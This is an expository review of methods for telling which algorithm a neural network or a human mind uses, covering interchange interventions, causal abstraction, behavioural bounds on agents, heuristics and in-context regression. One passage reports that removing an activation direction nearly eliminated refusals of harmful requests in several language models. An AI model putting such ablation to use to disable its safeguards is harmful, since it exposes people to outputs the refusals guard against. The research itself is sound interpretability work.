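Even complete recordings may not show which values a system uses. Morrison and colleagues trained 100 small networks to compute 2x + 2 and asked which of two procedures each network resembled more, doubling x and then adding 2, or adding 1 and then doubling. With a linear formula, they could read both 2x and x + 1 perfectly from every hidden layer. This did not distinguish the procedures, because both values are simple functions of the input and would be readable whichever one the network followed.

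They then measured how quickly the networks learned new tasks. A network that doubles first should learn 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4, and one that adds first should learn 4x + 4 faster. Of the 100 networks, 13 followed the first pattern on at least five of six such pairs of tasks, and 54 followed the second. If the outcomes had been coin flips, only about 22 networks would have shown either pattern so consistently. The networks' accuracy on the original task, even on inputs far outside the training range, did not predict which pattern they followed.

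Learning speed therefore reflects a real difference between the networks, but it is less clear that the difference lies in their algorithms. Morrison and colleagues mention a hand-built network for which learning speed and an inspection of its parts suggest different algorithms. They consider treating learning speed itself as the standard, which would change what it means to say that a network uses a particular algorithm.

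A more direct approach is to change an internal value and observe the effect. Geiger and colleagues adopt the view that a part of a system represents something only if the part carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the part can misrepresent the thing. Reading off a value tests only the first condition. An interchange intervention also tests the second, by replacing part of the system's internal state with the state that a different input produces.

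He and colleagues used this method on recurrent networks that read six binary digits and report whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Suppose the hypothesis is that a particular set of hidden units carries this information. The test then has four steps:

1. Run the network on the first three digits of a "base" sequence, such as 100, which contains an odd number of 1s. Separately, run it on a "donor" sequence, such as 110, which contains an even number.
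2. Copy the activations of the chosen units from the donor run into the base run, and leave the other units unchanged.
3. Let the network read three more digits, such as 010, and record its answer.
4. Compare the answer with the one that the donor sequence requires. Without the intervention, the correct answer is "even", because 100010 contains two 1s. If the chosen units carry the information, the answer should now be "odd", because 110010 contains three.

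In half of the 512 combinations of base, donor and continuation, base and donor require the same answer, so copying no units would succeed about half the time. He and colleagues counted a set of units as sufficient if the intervention succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

### Equal accuracy, different circuits

He and colleagues trained 30 of these networks, each with six hidden units, from different random starting weights. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy, but the smallest sufficient set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Accuracy therefore did not determine how many units carried the information.

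A difference in the size of the smallest sufficient set need not mean a difference in algorithm. In one network, the best set of three units rose above the 90 per cent threshold between two points in training, so the size of the smallest sufficient set fell from four to three. The underlying change may have been slight, and the network's accuracy was 100 per cent at both points. Establishing the size can also take a very large number of trials when the best set is close to the threshold, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap.

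The same method works on language models. He and colleagues tested attention heads, the separate parts of an attention layer. In one task, a sentence names two people, repeats one of the names as the giver of a drink, and breaks off before naming the receiver. The model should supply the name that appeared only once. The base and donor sentences differ in which name is repeated, and the intervention succeeds if the model then prefers the donor's answer. The intervention needed three of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It needed two heads in each of five models with the same layout, which another group trained and which differed only in their random starting point. All six models were at least 98.9 per cent accurate.

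He and colleagues then audited seven newer models with up to 7.6 billion weights. Before each audit, they registered a claim that "at most k heads are sufficient" and a predicted range for the number of interventions needed to certify it. They certified 220 of 223 such claims. Certification took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions, and the number fell within the predicted range for 89 per cent of the certified claims. Every certified set of heads also passed on a fresh sample of prompts.

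Showing that no smaller set would do took much more work, because one sufficient set proves that k heads are enough, but proving that fewer are not enough requires evidence against every smaller set. Excluding all pairs of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. He and colleagues could establish the exact minimum size for only six of the 16 combinations of model and task. In one family of models, recalling the capitals of countries required exactly two heads in a model with 1.5 billion weights, and exactly three in both a smaller and a larger one.

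The usual practice is to measure a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and compare it with the threshold. This was unreliable when the true success rate was close to the threshold. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, the method accepted it 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent with 2,000. The certificates accepted no such claim in 3,600 audits of language models.

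The certified claims are much narrower than a claim of process match. Each concerns one kind of prompt and one kind of intervention, in which the experimenter replaces the outputs of heads at the last position in the text. Heads that pass this test may compute the answer or only pass on an answer that earlier parts of the model computed. The number of heads doesn't show which steps they carry out or whether they do the same job in other tasks.

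The audit of a safety mechanism has similar limits. In the five models that most often refused harmful requests, He and colleagues looked for a fixed pattern of activation across many internal units (a "direction") on which refusal depends. Removing one such pattern reduced refusals of harmful requests from between 65 and 91 per cent to at most 1.4 per cent, and adding one made the models refuse nearly all harmless requests. This is strong evidence that the pattern affects refusal, but it does not show how a model recognises a harmful request.

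### When almost any network implements any algorithm

Knowing that certain units carry the relevant information does not establish that a network follows a particular algorithm. To establish that, researchers need to compare the whole causal structure of the network with that of the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues propose doing this with the theory of causal abstraction, which treats an algorithm as a simplified causal model of the system. The simplified model groups many low-level variables into a few and leaves others out.

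A causal model consists of variables and rules, and each rule computes one variable's value from the values of others. An intervention replaces a rule with a fixed value. An algorithm is an abstraction of a system if intervening on the system and then simplifying the result always gives the same outcome as simplifying the system first and then making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

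Geiger and colleagues use a task in which someone sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches, and compares the two results.

They describe a small hand-built network that implements this algorithm. Numbers represent the objects. One unit computes how much the first number in a pair exceeds the second, and another computes the reverse. Both are zero if the pair matches, so together they correspond to the first step of the algorithm. In an interchange intervention, the base might have two matching pairs, and the donor might have a mismatched pair followed by a matching one. Copying the two units' values from donor to base should change the answer from "yes" to "no", and it does.

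Trained networks rarely have a separate group of units for each step of a computation. In earlier work on a network that had learned this task, Geiger and colleagues found no groups of units that matched the steps. They found the steps only after rotating the axes used to describe a layer's activations, so that each new axis combined several units.

A rotation is a simple translation between network and algorithm, but more complex translations can make the comparison meaningless. Geiger and colleagues describe a device that computes the final answer directly from all four objects. It also records whether the first pair matches, but this record has no effect on the answer. The device never computes whether the second pair matches. An observer can still infer this, because the second pair matches exactly when the record and the answer agree ("matches" with "yes", or "doesn't match" with "no").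 Under a translation based on this fact, the device counts as implementing the three-step algorithm.

The interventions that correspond to the algorithm show what is wrong. To make the device behave as if the first pair didn't match, the experimenter has to change the record and also replace the rule for the answer with one that depends only on the second pair, which in effect supplies the step that the device lacks.

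The theorem by Sutter and colleagues shows how general this problem is. As Geiger and colleagues report it, with no limit on translations, one exists that matches the algorithm to any network that solves the task, provided the network is large enough to hold the algorithm and its layers roughly preserve the differences between their inputs. Hardly any network that gives the right answers could then falsify a claim of process match. In practice, Sutter and colleagues found these translations very hard to construct.

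Geiger and colleagues still accept the permissive definition of implementation, since each translation would, in principle, allow complete control over the system's behaviour. But they argue that an implementation explains little unless it helps to predict what the system does with new inputs. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces. If the child uses the three-step algorithm, they should also succeed when up and down arrows replace the faces, and the same internal state should register whether the arrows match. A translation fitted only to faces may fail on the arrows.

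Some evidence suggests that this requirement is useful. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who allowed only linear translations. Locating an algorithm's variables inside a model helped them predict whether the model would answer correctly on altered versions of a task, such as one with the price in a different currency.

Generalisation doesn't settle which translations to allow. Allowing only linear ones excludes many contrived cases, but it can also exclude real mechanisms. Some small recurrent networks store a sequence of symbols by encoding each symbol's position in the size of the activation, and no linear translation can separate the symbols. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to depend on the kind of system and the kind of task.

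### What behaviour does bound

Observers who cannot look inside a system may still be able to rule out some of its future actions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how far this is possible for a system that acts as if it chose the best option according to an internal model of cause and effect. They assume that this model correctly predicts the effects of the system's decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it. The system only has to act as if it chose this way, so the results hold for any internal process that leads to such choices.

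The main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the observed environment, 40 per cent of patients have a particular blood pressure level. All of these patients do well with treatment A, and half of them do well with treatment B. The system then has to treat people who also take a second drug that brings everyone to this blood pressure level.

The observer has never seen how the other 60 per cent of patients would respond at that level. Anywhere from none to all of them might do well, so the overall success rate is between 40 and 100 per cent for treatment A, and between 20 and 80 per cent for treatment B. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit every observation. In one, A succeeds in 80 per cent of cases and B in 20 per cent. In the other, A succeeds in 40 per cent and B in 80 per cent. The observer therefore cannot tell which treatment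 the system will choose.

The ranges narrow as the new situation becomes more like the old one. If 90 per cent of the observed patients had been at that level, with the same success rates among them, A would succeed in at least 90 per cent of cases and B in at most 55 per cent. The observer could then be sure that the system would choose A. With these success rates, the observer can be sure whenever more than two-thirds of the observed patients were at that level.

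Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition of this kind for exactly when an observer can rule out a decision after a known intervention. Watching the system in several environments can narrow the ranges further. If the observer knows that the environment has changed but not how, they cannot rule out any decision from the system's behaviour.

The assumptions may be too generous for real systems, which can have inaccurate beliefs or pursue goals their makers did not intend. Modest errors widen the bounds but do not remove them. In the original example, treatment A could be worse than B by at most 40 percentage points. If the system's beliefs can differ from the observed frequencies by a total of up to 0.1, the maximum rises to 55 points.

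Even under the original assumptions, behaviour does not reveal some of the system's beliefs. One is whether the system expects that a patient would have done equally well as a member of a different social group, which is a common criterion of fairness. If outcomes are scored from 0 to 1, behaviour narrows the expected difference only to an interval of width 1 that always includes zero. An observer therefore cannot conclude from behaviour alone that the system believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, or that it believes they are close to fair.

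## Experiments on people and the idea of the mind as a statistician

Psychologists who study perception and judgement can rarely replace a value inside the system they study, so they compare rival mechanisms mainly by looking at behaviour. Many of the mechanisms they have proposed since the 1950s come from statistics. In these accounts, people detect faint sounds, identify causes and estimate probabilities by unconsciously doing calculations that a researcher would do on paper.

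### From statistical tools to theories of the mind

Gigerenzer (1991), in *From Tools to Theories*, argued that such proposals owed more to psychologists' own methods than to new findings about people. He thought that researchers who use a tool every day begin to think of the mind in terms of that tool, and that colleagues who also use it accept the resulting theory more readily. The timing fits his account. By 1955, more than 80 per cent of experimental articles in leading psychology journals used inferential statistics, the methods for drawing conclusions from samples, and theories that treat the mind as a statistician became widely accepted only after that.

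One of them was Harold Kelley's 1967 theory of how people identify causes. Kelley proposed that ordinary people unconsciously perform an analysis of variance, as behavioural scientists do deliberately. This method divides the variation in a set of measurements into parts associated with different factors and a remainder associated with none. By 1967, about 70 per cent of experimental articles used it.

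Suppose a participant learns how often two people laugh at two comedians:

| | Comedian A | Comedian B |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% of performances | 10% of performances |
| Ben | 90% of performances | 10% of performances |

The overall average is 50 per cent. The comedians' averages lie 40 points above and below it, while Anna and Ben both average exactly 50. All the variation is between comedians, so an analysis of variance would attribute the laughter to comedian A. A participant who merely noticed that the columns differ and the rows don't would reach the same conclusion. The experimenter has left participants little to work out, having already listed the possible causes and supplied a frequency for every combination. Participants can't answer that Anna laughed because a friend nudged her, since the table doesn't include that cause.

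To separate the two mechanisms, an experimenter could use the other half of the method, the F test, which asks whether a difference is large compared with ordinary variation. Suppose that laughter has a score, that the averages for two comedians differ by 2 points, and that scores for the same comedian vary with a standard deviation of 4. With n performances by each comedian,

F = n × 2² / (2 × 4²) = n / 8

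With five performances each, F is about 0.6, far below the usual threshold of 5.3. With a hundred each, F is 12.5, well above the threshold of 3.9 for a sample of that size. Someone who ran the analysis would blame the comedian only in the second case, whereas someone who just compared averages would give the same answer in both.

Gigerenzer describes how analysis of variance also changed the experiments. It needs repeated observations, so researchers after Kelley told participants how often events occurred. Frequencies had played no part in the earlier work of Albert Michotte, who used moving dots to make people see one object push or chase another, or of Jean Piaget, who distinguished 17 kinds of causality in children's thinking. The way psychologists used the tool also shaped the theory. Nineteenth-century astronomers used similar tests to reject suspicious data while keeping their hypotheses.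 Gigerenzer suggests that if Kelley had worked in that period, he would have described a mind that tests its data against its expectations.

He also looked for similar ideas from before the tools became standard. In the 1940s, Egon Brunswik compared perception to a statistician who calculates correlations, but experimental psychologists associated that method with a rival branch of their field. One of them, Ernest Hilgard, called correlation "an instrument of the devil". In 1927, L. L. Thurstone published a model of perceptual judgement that was mathematically equivalent to the later signal detection theory. In that theory, the mind decides whether a signal is present by weighing two kinds of error, as a statistician does when testing a hypothesis. Thurstone never interpreted his equations this way, so the same mathematics can be used with or without claiming that the mind works like a statistician.

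Gigerenzer knew of only one case of each kind, which is limited support for a historical thesis. A theory's origin also doesn't show that it is false, and Gigerenzer accepts that tools can suggest useful theories. His account does explain how a field could favour a proposed mechanism before anyone had ruled out its rivals.

### How the verdict on human statistics was reversed

In 1967, Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach reviewed more than 160 experiments on people's statistical intuitions and concluded that probability theory and statistics could be the basis for models of human inference. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman concluded that people rely on a few heuristics, simple rules that often work but sometimes lead to severe errors. *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2021) investigates whether a change in experimental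 methods contributed to this reversal.

In a 1965 experiment by Ward Edwards and colleagues, participants imagined two bags of poker chips, one with 70 per cent red chips and the other with 70 per cent blue. The experimenter chose a bag by tossing a coin and showed them 12 chips from it, one at a time. After each chip, they estimated the probability that the bag was the mostly red one. By Bayes' rule, each red chip multiplies the odds in favour of that bag by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so eight red and four blue chips give odds of about 30 to 1. Participants learned the answer after each sequence before starting again with new bags. Their estimates moved in the right direction but not far enough, an error known as conservatism.

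Kahneman and Tversky's 1972 version described the whole sample in writing and asked for a single estimate. A year later they gave participants short personality sketches and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer. The sketches were supposedly drawn at random from a group of 70 lawyers and 30 engineers, or of 30 lawyers and 70 engineers. Participants judged mainly by how well the sketch fitted the stereotype of an engineer and gave too little weight to the base rates, the shares of the two professions in the group. Edwards had found the opposite error, that people gave base rates too much weight. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people are "not Bayesian at all".

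To find out whether these experiments were typical, Lejarraga and Hertwig retrieved the studies behind the 1967 review, which contained 163 experiments on people. They compared these with the 30 experiments in four articles that Kahneman and Tversky published between 1971 and 1973. Two raters, one of them Lejarraga, coded every experiment independently and settled their disagreements in person.

| Feature of the experiment | 1967 review | Kahneman and Tversky |
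|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 56% | 0% |
| Practice | 40% | 7% |
| Physical materials, such as chips or dice | 66% | 3% |
| Questions about people rather than objects | 3% | 78% |
| Median number of responses per participant | 77.5 | 3 |

The two groups offered participants payment or other incentives about equally often, in 37 and 33 per cent of experiments, so incentives are unlikely to explain the different conclusions. Lejarraga and Hertwig then coded later research on Bayesian reasoning and three biases, which brought the total to 604 experiments. Practice and feedback remained rare, and the median number of responses ranged from 4.5 to 16 depending on the topic.

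The new method was cheap and quick, which probably helped it spread. Citation habits also favoured the pessimistic view. Morais and Hertwig, in *Experimental Methods Are Not Neutral Tools*, mention an analysis of articles from 1972 to 1981 in which reports of poor performance were almost six times as likely to be cited as reports of good performance.

The coding records only how researchers ran their experiments. Lejarraga and Hertwig acknowledge that the original studies cannot show which method produces better reasoning, because they report incompatible measures. Edwards plotted many judgements by each of five people, whereas Kahneman and Tversky reported the median answers of groups of about 56. Several features of the experiments also changed together, so the coding cannot separate the effect of feedback from, for example, the effect of asking about people instead of chips. Random error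 in people's estimates may also have contributed. It pulls answers away from the extremes, which can look like conservatism or base-rate neglect depending on the numbers in the task.

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that vary the format. Armstrong and Spaniol gave 80 younger and 80 older adults information about medical screening tests, either as written statistics or as a slideshow of individual cases. Errors were about five times as large with the written statistics. In a study by Schulze and Hertwig, adults gave the correct probability in 18 per cent of responses after reading a description and in 79 per cent after experiencing cases. These results support the view that format affects accuracy. Experience doesn't remove every bias, however, since people who learn from it tend to choose as if they gave rare events too little weight.

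A correct answer after experience still doesn't show that people apply Bayes' rule. Suppose that 10 of 100 patients are ill, that the test is positive for 8 of them, and that it is also positive for 9 of the 90 healthy patients. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a patient with a positive test is ill is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.47

Someone who has seen the cases can reach the same answer by remembering that 8 of the 17 patients who tested positive were ill. This requires counting rather than combining three probabilities, so the two formats may lead people to use different procedures.

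According to Lejarraga and Hertwig, the earlier researchers used statistics to predict behaviour and did not mean that people perform a statistician's calculations. Kahneman and Tversky denied that people's answers follow the rules of probability even approximately, but they also proposed that people reach those answers by using heuristics. Evidence that people perform well therefore counts against the first claim without necessarily refuting the second.

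Even the accuracy of people's answers depends on the standard used to judge them. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 85 per cent of a city's cabs are green and 15 per cent are blue. A witness who is right 80 per cent of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. Using the city's shares as prior probabilities, the probability that the cab was blue is 0.12 / 0.29, or 41 per cent. Participants' median answer was 80 per cent, which Tversky and Kahneman regarded as neglect of the base rate. Gigerenzer points out that 80 per cent is correct if both colours are equally likely beforehand. That assumption may be defensible, because a colour's share of the city's cabs is not necessarily its share of the cabs in accidents at night.

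### Catching a ball without calculating where it lands

A fielder who catches a high ball reaches the right place at the right time, as if they had calculated its trajectory. They could instead be using the gaze heuristic. In its simplest form, the fielder looks at a ball that is already high in the air and runs so that the angle of gaze stays constant. Lejarraga and Hertwig use ball catching to illustrate how people can adjust continuously to one piece of visual information instead of choosing a spot in advance.

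A related rule covers the whole flight. It uses the tangent of the gaze angle, which is the ball's height above eye level divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. Leaving air resistance aside, suppose that a ball has horizontal speed v and will come down to eye level at time T, exactly where the fielder stands. At time t,

tangent = ½gt(T − t) / v(T − t) = gt / 2v

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The tangent therefore rises at a constant rate. If the ball is going to land elsewhere, the rate changes. The figures below are for a ball that travels 60 metres in four seconds, with g rounded to 10.

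| Fielder's position | Tangent after 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m, so the ball will land behind | 0.43 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 60 m, where the ball will land | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 70 m, so the ball will land in front | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

A fielder can therefore run backwards when the tangent speeds up and forwards when it slows down. The rule doesn't require an estimate of speed, distance or landing point, and it works even when wind or air resistance has slowed the ball. When the ball comes down to eye level, its height is zero, so the tangent can stay above zero only if the ball's distance from the fielder is also zero.

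Both mechanisms lead to a catch, but they predict different running. A fielder who has calculated the landing point can run straight there and wait, while one who follows the rule keeps adjusting and arrives with the ball. McLeod and Dienes (1996) filmed skilled fielders running forwards and backwards for balls from a machine, and found that they ran at speeds that kept the tangent rising steadily. Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) used virtual reality to change the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight, and found that the fielders' movements fitted the visual rule better than the prediction of a landing point.

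These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that fielders calculate the landing point once and then run to it. They are weaker evidence against the idea that fielders keep revising their estimate, since those fielders would also adjust their path as they ran. To rule out this second idea, an experimenter needs a disturbance for which revising the estimate and following the visual rule would produce different movements.

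### Recombining what people have learned

In *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action*, Maloney and Zhang (2010) describe two uses of Bayesian decision theory in perception research. Some researchers use it only to calculate the best possible performance and compare people's performance with it. Others propose that perception itself is Bayesian inference. The theory combines the prior (how common each state of the world is), the likelihood (how probable each sensory signal is in each state), and the gain function (the reward for each action in each state).

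Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argue that near-ideal performance is necessary for the second claim but weak evidence for it. They show that a process with little resemblance to Bayesian theory can combine visual cues almost optimally. For example, suppose sight suggests a length of 10 cm and touch, which has twice the variance, suggests 13 cm. The best estimate gives sight twice the weight and comes to 11 cm. A system could learn such responses by trial and error without representing either variance. Weisswange, Rothkopf and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Cue Integration as a Developmental Outcome of Reward Mediated Learning*, found that an algorithm can learn this kind of cue combination from rewards, without a model of its surroundings.

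Maloney and Mamassian propose transfer tests, in which people perform a new task in familiar surroundings or a familiar task in new surroundings. A system that computes its answers from separately learned parts should adjust at once, whereas one that has stored a response for each situation has to relearn.

Signal detection provides a simple example. A participant has to say whether a faint signal is present. The strength of what they perceive varies around 0 without a signal and around 1 with one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The best policy is to answer "yes" above a certain cut-off:

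cut-off = 0.5 + ln[(P(absent) × reward for a correct "no") / (P(present) × reward for a correct "yes")]

| How often a signal occurs | Reward for a correct "yes" | Reward for a correct "no" | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 1.89 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 1.19 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 1 | 2.58 |

Suppose participants practise the first three conditions and then learn that the fourth applies. They should move to a cut-off of 2.58 straight away if they combine frequency and reward correctly, but if they have stored three cut-offs, they have none for this condition. The experimenter has to withhold feedback or look only at the earliest trials, because with enough feedback anyone could learn the fourth cut-off.

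Successful transfer rules out a stored table, but not every other explanation. Rare signals raise the cut-off by 1.39 and the lower reward raises it by 0.69. A participant who just added these two shifts to the original cut-off would also get 2.58, because taking logarithms turns the multiplication in the formula into addition. Failure is ambiguous too, since a participant who computes correctly may have learned the frequencies or rewards badly.

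An experimenter can also change the signal frequency and the reward together so that the best response stays the same. For example, if signals become rare (20 per cent) but a correct "yes" now earns 4 instead of 1, the best cut-off stays at 0.5. A participant who has stored the cut-off can keep using it, but one who computes it has to update both the frequency and the reward, and may perform worse for a while if either takes longer to learn than the other. The two-step choice task, a test of planning, likewise relies on how people respond after a single informative event.

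Schutt, Yoo and colleagues (2023) see strong evidence that people take prior information and sensory uncertainty into account. They add that the success of Bayesian models doesn't necessarily mean people perform the full Bayesian computation.

### Response times and characteristic errors

Even when all the answers are correct, some may take longer than others. A child who adds by counting up from the larger number needs two steps for 7 + 2 and five for 7 + 5, so the second sum should take longer. A child who remembers both answers equally well should take about the same time over each. However, children may practise small sums more often and so recall them faster. An experimenter could give the children extra practice on 7 + 5, but a child who had been counting might then start to remember the answer instead. Response times can exclude particular versions of a mechanism, but, as in the dispute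 about mental images, a theorist can usually construct another version that fits.

Taylor and colleagues (2022) recommend "signature testing" for comparing humans, animals and machines. In a signature test, researchers look for the errors, biases and limits that a particular mechanism should produce, including on problems that the system usually gets right. In many other experiments, they check only whether an animal or machine solves a problem.

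Kahneman and Tversky's 1972 experiment contains a test of this kind. Suppose someone chooses one of two decks at random. Two-thirds of the cards in the first deck carry an X, but only one-third of those in the second do. By Bayes' rule, each X drawn doubles the odds in favour of the first deck, and each other card halves them. A sample with four Xs and two other cards therefore gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, while eight Xs and four others give 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. Someone who judges by the proportion of Xs would give the same answer both times. The test is more informative than a single wrong estimate because it predicts which samples should produce the same mistake.

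A behavioural signature supports a mechanism only to the extent that rival mechanisms would not produce it. Any well-adapted memory might show the delays that Anderson studied, whatever its mechanism. A signature is more convincing if it appears in cases where it makes performance worse.

### The dispute over as-if models

Many Bayesian models in psychology are deliberately as-if descriptions. *How to Explain Behavior?* (Gigerenzer, 2020) quotes Tenenbaum and Griffiths, who wrote that they did not claim the mind directly implements any of their calculations. They offered the calculations as reasons "why minds compute the way that they do". One defence of this approach is that someone who knew only the circuits of Marr's cash register might not realise that it adds. A model of the best solution can also identify what information matters in a task and how far people fall short of that solution.

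Gigerenzer, a critic of the approach, compares it to the earth-centred model of the planets and contrasts it with Kepler's attempt to describe how they actually move. Gigerenzer also argues that as-if models of optimal choice apply only to situations of risk, such as roulette, where people know all the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Someone hiring a professor or starting a company can't list everything that might happen. Nobody can calculate the best choice in such cases, so a heuristic cannot approximate it.

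He proposes two ways to recognise an as-if model. First, a model that requires computations no mind could carry out cannot describe the process. Second, only false predictions about behaviour can refute an as-if model, whereas false predictions about the steps can refute a process model. A single theory may contain parts of both kinds.

One of Gigerenzer's examples is the recognition heuristic, in which someone who recognises only one of two cities infers that it is the larger. In one study, German students' judgements about which of two Swiss cities had more inhabitants agreed with the heuristic 89 per cent of the time. For judgements of distance from the centre of Switzerland, where recognition is almost useless, the figure was 54 per cent. The students apparently adapted their strategy to the question. But agreement with the heuristic doesn't show that the students used it, because people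 who recognise a city often know other facts that suggest it is large.

The heuristic also makes a more distinctive prediction, which is that people who know less can sometimes do better. Suppose that recognition gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, other knowledge 60 per cent and guessing 50 per cent. There are 45 pairs among ten cities. Someone who recognises five of the cities can use recognition for 25 pairs, uses other knowledge for 10 and guesses for 10:

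25 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.5 = 31 correct answers

Someone who recognises all ten must rely on other knowledge throughout and expects only 27. This pattern is better evidence for the heuristic than ordinary accuracy is, because a model in which extra knowledge always helps would predict the opposite.

In Gigerenzer's other main example, a study of 628 used-car dealers, 97 per cent set an initial price, kept it for about four weeks on average, and lowered it if the car had not sold. Standard economic models assume instead that dealers constantly adjust prices to the latest market news. A defender of as-if models could reply that changing a price takes time and effort, and that a model that included these might also predict few changes. Researchers could separate the two explanations by looking at what happens when demand rises sharply in the second week. A dealer who follows the rule would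 leave the price alone, whereas the revised economic model predicts an increase whenever the expected gain outweighs the time and effort.

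## Least squares: what happens when the inputs change

Least squares finds the best-fitting line for any set of examples, but a network is trained on only certain kinds. Researchers can therefore test whether a network uses least squares by giving it unfamiliar inputs and checking whether its predictions still match those of least squares. If they don't, the network isn't using least squares on those inputs, but the mismatch may come from a part of the network that has little to do with line fitting.

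### What researchers found in 2022

Garg and colleagues tried several changes on their network, which had learned to predict y from an x of 20 numbers. In one test, each of the 20 numbers kept the same sign in all the examples, while the new x could have any combination of signs and so was usually far from every example. With 40 examples the error was 0.004, higher than the 0.0006 on familiar lists but much lower than the error from averaging similar examples. In another test, they confined all the inputs to a random 10-dimensional subspace of the 20-dimensional space (a flat sheet through the origin, for example, is a two-dimensional subspace of ordinary space). Least squares needs only 10 examples there, and the network's error was 0.036 with 10 and 0.0014 with 20.

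Like least squares, the network was also sensitive to noise. Suppose the true slope is 2 and the only example has x = 0.1. Its y should be 0.2, but if noise raises it to 1.2, least squares returns a slope of 12. With 20 weights, the problem is worst at around 20 examples, when least squares fits all the noise exactly. The network was trained on data without noise, but its error showed a similar peak when the examples were noisy. Ridge regression would have done better on these examples, so adaptation to the noisy task can't explain the resemblance.

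Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, compared transformers with several methods on problems with eight inputs per example. Without noise, their best network agreed closely with least squares, even with fewer than eight examples. In that case many sets of weights fit perfectly, and least squares by convention uses the smallest. With noisy training data, the closest match was ridge regression with the best penalty for that amount of noise. The posterior-mean derivation predicts both results for any network that does well.

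The best match also changed with the number of layers. One-layer networks came closest to a single step of gradient descent, those with two to four layers to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. Akyürek and colleagues describe these changes as transitions between algorithms. However, even the closest match for the one-layer networks was poor, so they may have used none of the methods compared.

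Akyürek and colleagues looked for the steps by training separate small networks, called probes, to read two quantities from the activations of a 16-layer transformer. The several-input version of Σxy became readable at around layer 7, and the set of least-squares weights at around layer 12. This order fits a calculation that forms Σxy first. Probes recovered Σxy much less well from a network trained on a single unchanging rule, which could predict without calculating it. But Morrison and colleagues found networks in which a value was readable without being a step in the computation, and Akyürek and colleagues did not alter either quantity to see whether the prediction changed.

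They also proved that a transformer can compute the direct formula for ridge regression, taking in one example at a time. The number of activations their construction needs grows with the square of the number of input variables. The trained networks used far fewer, which suggests that they worked differently. Hagiwara's 2026 construction is smaller, but it covers only one input variable.

### One layer, one gradient step

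von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, examined the weights themselves. They used a simplified transformer with "linear" attention, which leaves out softmax, the operation that turns attention scores into proportions adding up to 1. One such layer can carry out one step of gradient descent. It multiplies each example's x by the new x and by the example's y, adds up the products and scales the total. For the examples (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 7), a new x of 4 and a step size of 0.05, this gives

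0.05 × (1 × 4 × 3 + 2 × 4 × 2 + 3 × 4 × 7) = 5.6

Gradient descent from zero reaches a slope of 1.4 after one step and so also predicts 1.4 × 4 = 5.6.

von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer on problems with ten inputs and found that its weights matched this construction, apart from a difference in scale that has no effect on the output. A layer with weights halfway between the trained and the constructed ones performed equally well. When they widened the range of the inputs, the trained layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way. This is strong evidence of a process match, but the process is a single gradient step, which is a poor substitute for least squares. In the example, least squares predicts 8.

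Deeper networks did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps. Their predictions closely matched those of GD++, von Oswald and colleagues' name for a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. Suppose the squared inputs add up to 10 in one direction and 2 in another. A step size small enough for the first direction makes slow progress in the second. With its adjustable constant set to 0.05, GD++ multiplies the inputs by 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 in the first direction and by 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.9 in the second. The sums become 2.5 and 1.62, so a single step size suits both.

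For a five-layer network, von Oswald and colleagues had to fit the step size and the constant separately for each layer, ten numbers in all. The network's predictions then agreed almost perfectly with the fitted method's, but mixing the trained weights with the constructed ones increased the error. So the evidence for the deeper network is mainly that its outputs match those of a method they had adjusted to fit it. Transformers with ordinary softmax attention matched the construction less well.

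| Result | Claim it supports | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues' network predicts almost as well as least squares | Output match | Small errors remain where least squares makes none |
| It still does so with unfamiliar signs or in a random subspace | Generality, for these changes | Large changes of scale cause errors |
| Akyürek and colleagues' networks follow ridge regression when there is noise | Output match | Any good predictor would do the same |
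| Probes recover Σxy and the least-squares weights | Process match, weakly | The network may not use these values |
| von Oswald and colleagues' trained weights match a construction | Process match with one gradient step | One simplified layer |

None of these results supports reuse, since the researchers trained each network on a single family of problems.

### A network trained in half the space

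In the workshop paper *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) reversed the subspace test of Garg and colleagues. They trained a network of the same design on lists of up to 40 examples, but confined the training inputs to a random 10-dimensional subspace of the 20-dimensional space. They then tested the network on lists with inputs from the training subspace, from the 10 dimensions at right angles to it, or from the whole space.

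The test in the perpendicular dimensions is severe because least squares treats all directions alike. Rotating the inputs and the hidden weights together leaves its predictions unchanged. The same is true of ridge regression, gradient descent from zero and GD++. A network that ran any of these methods faithfully would do as well in the new dimensions as in the old.

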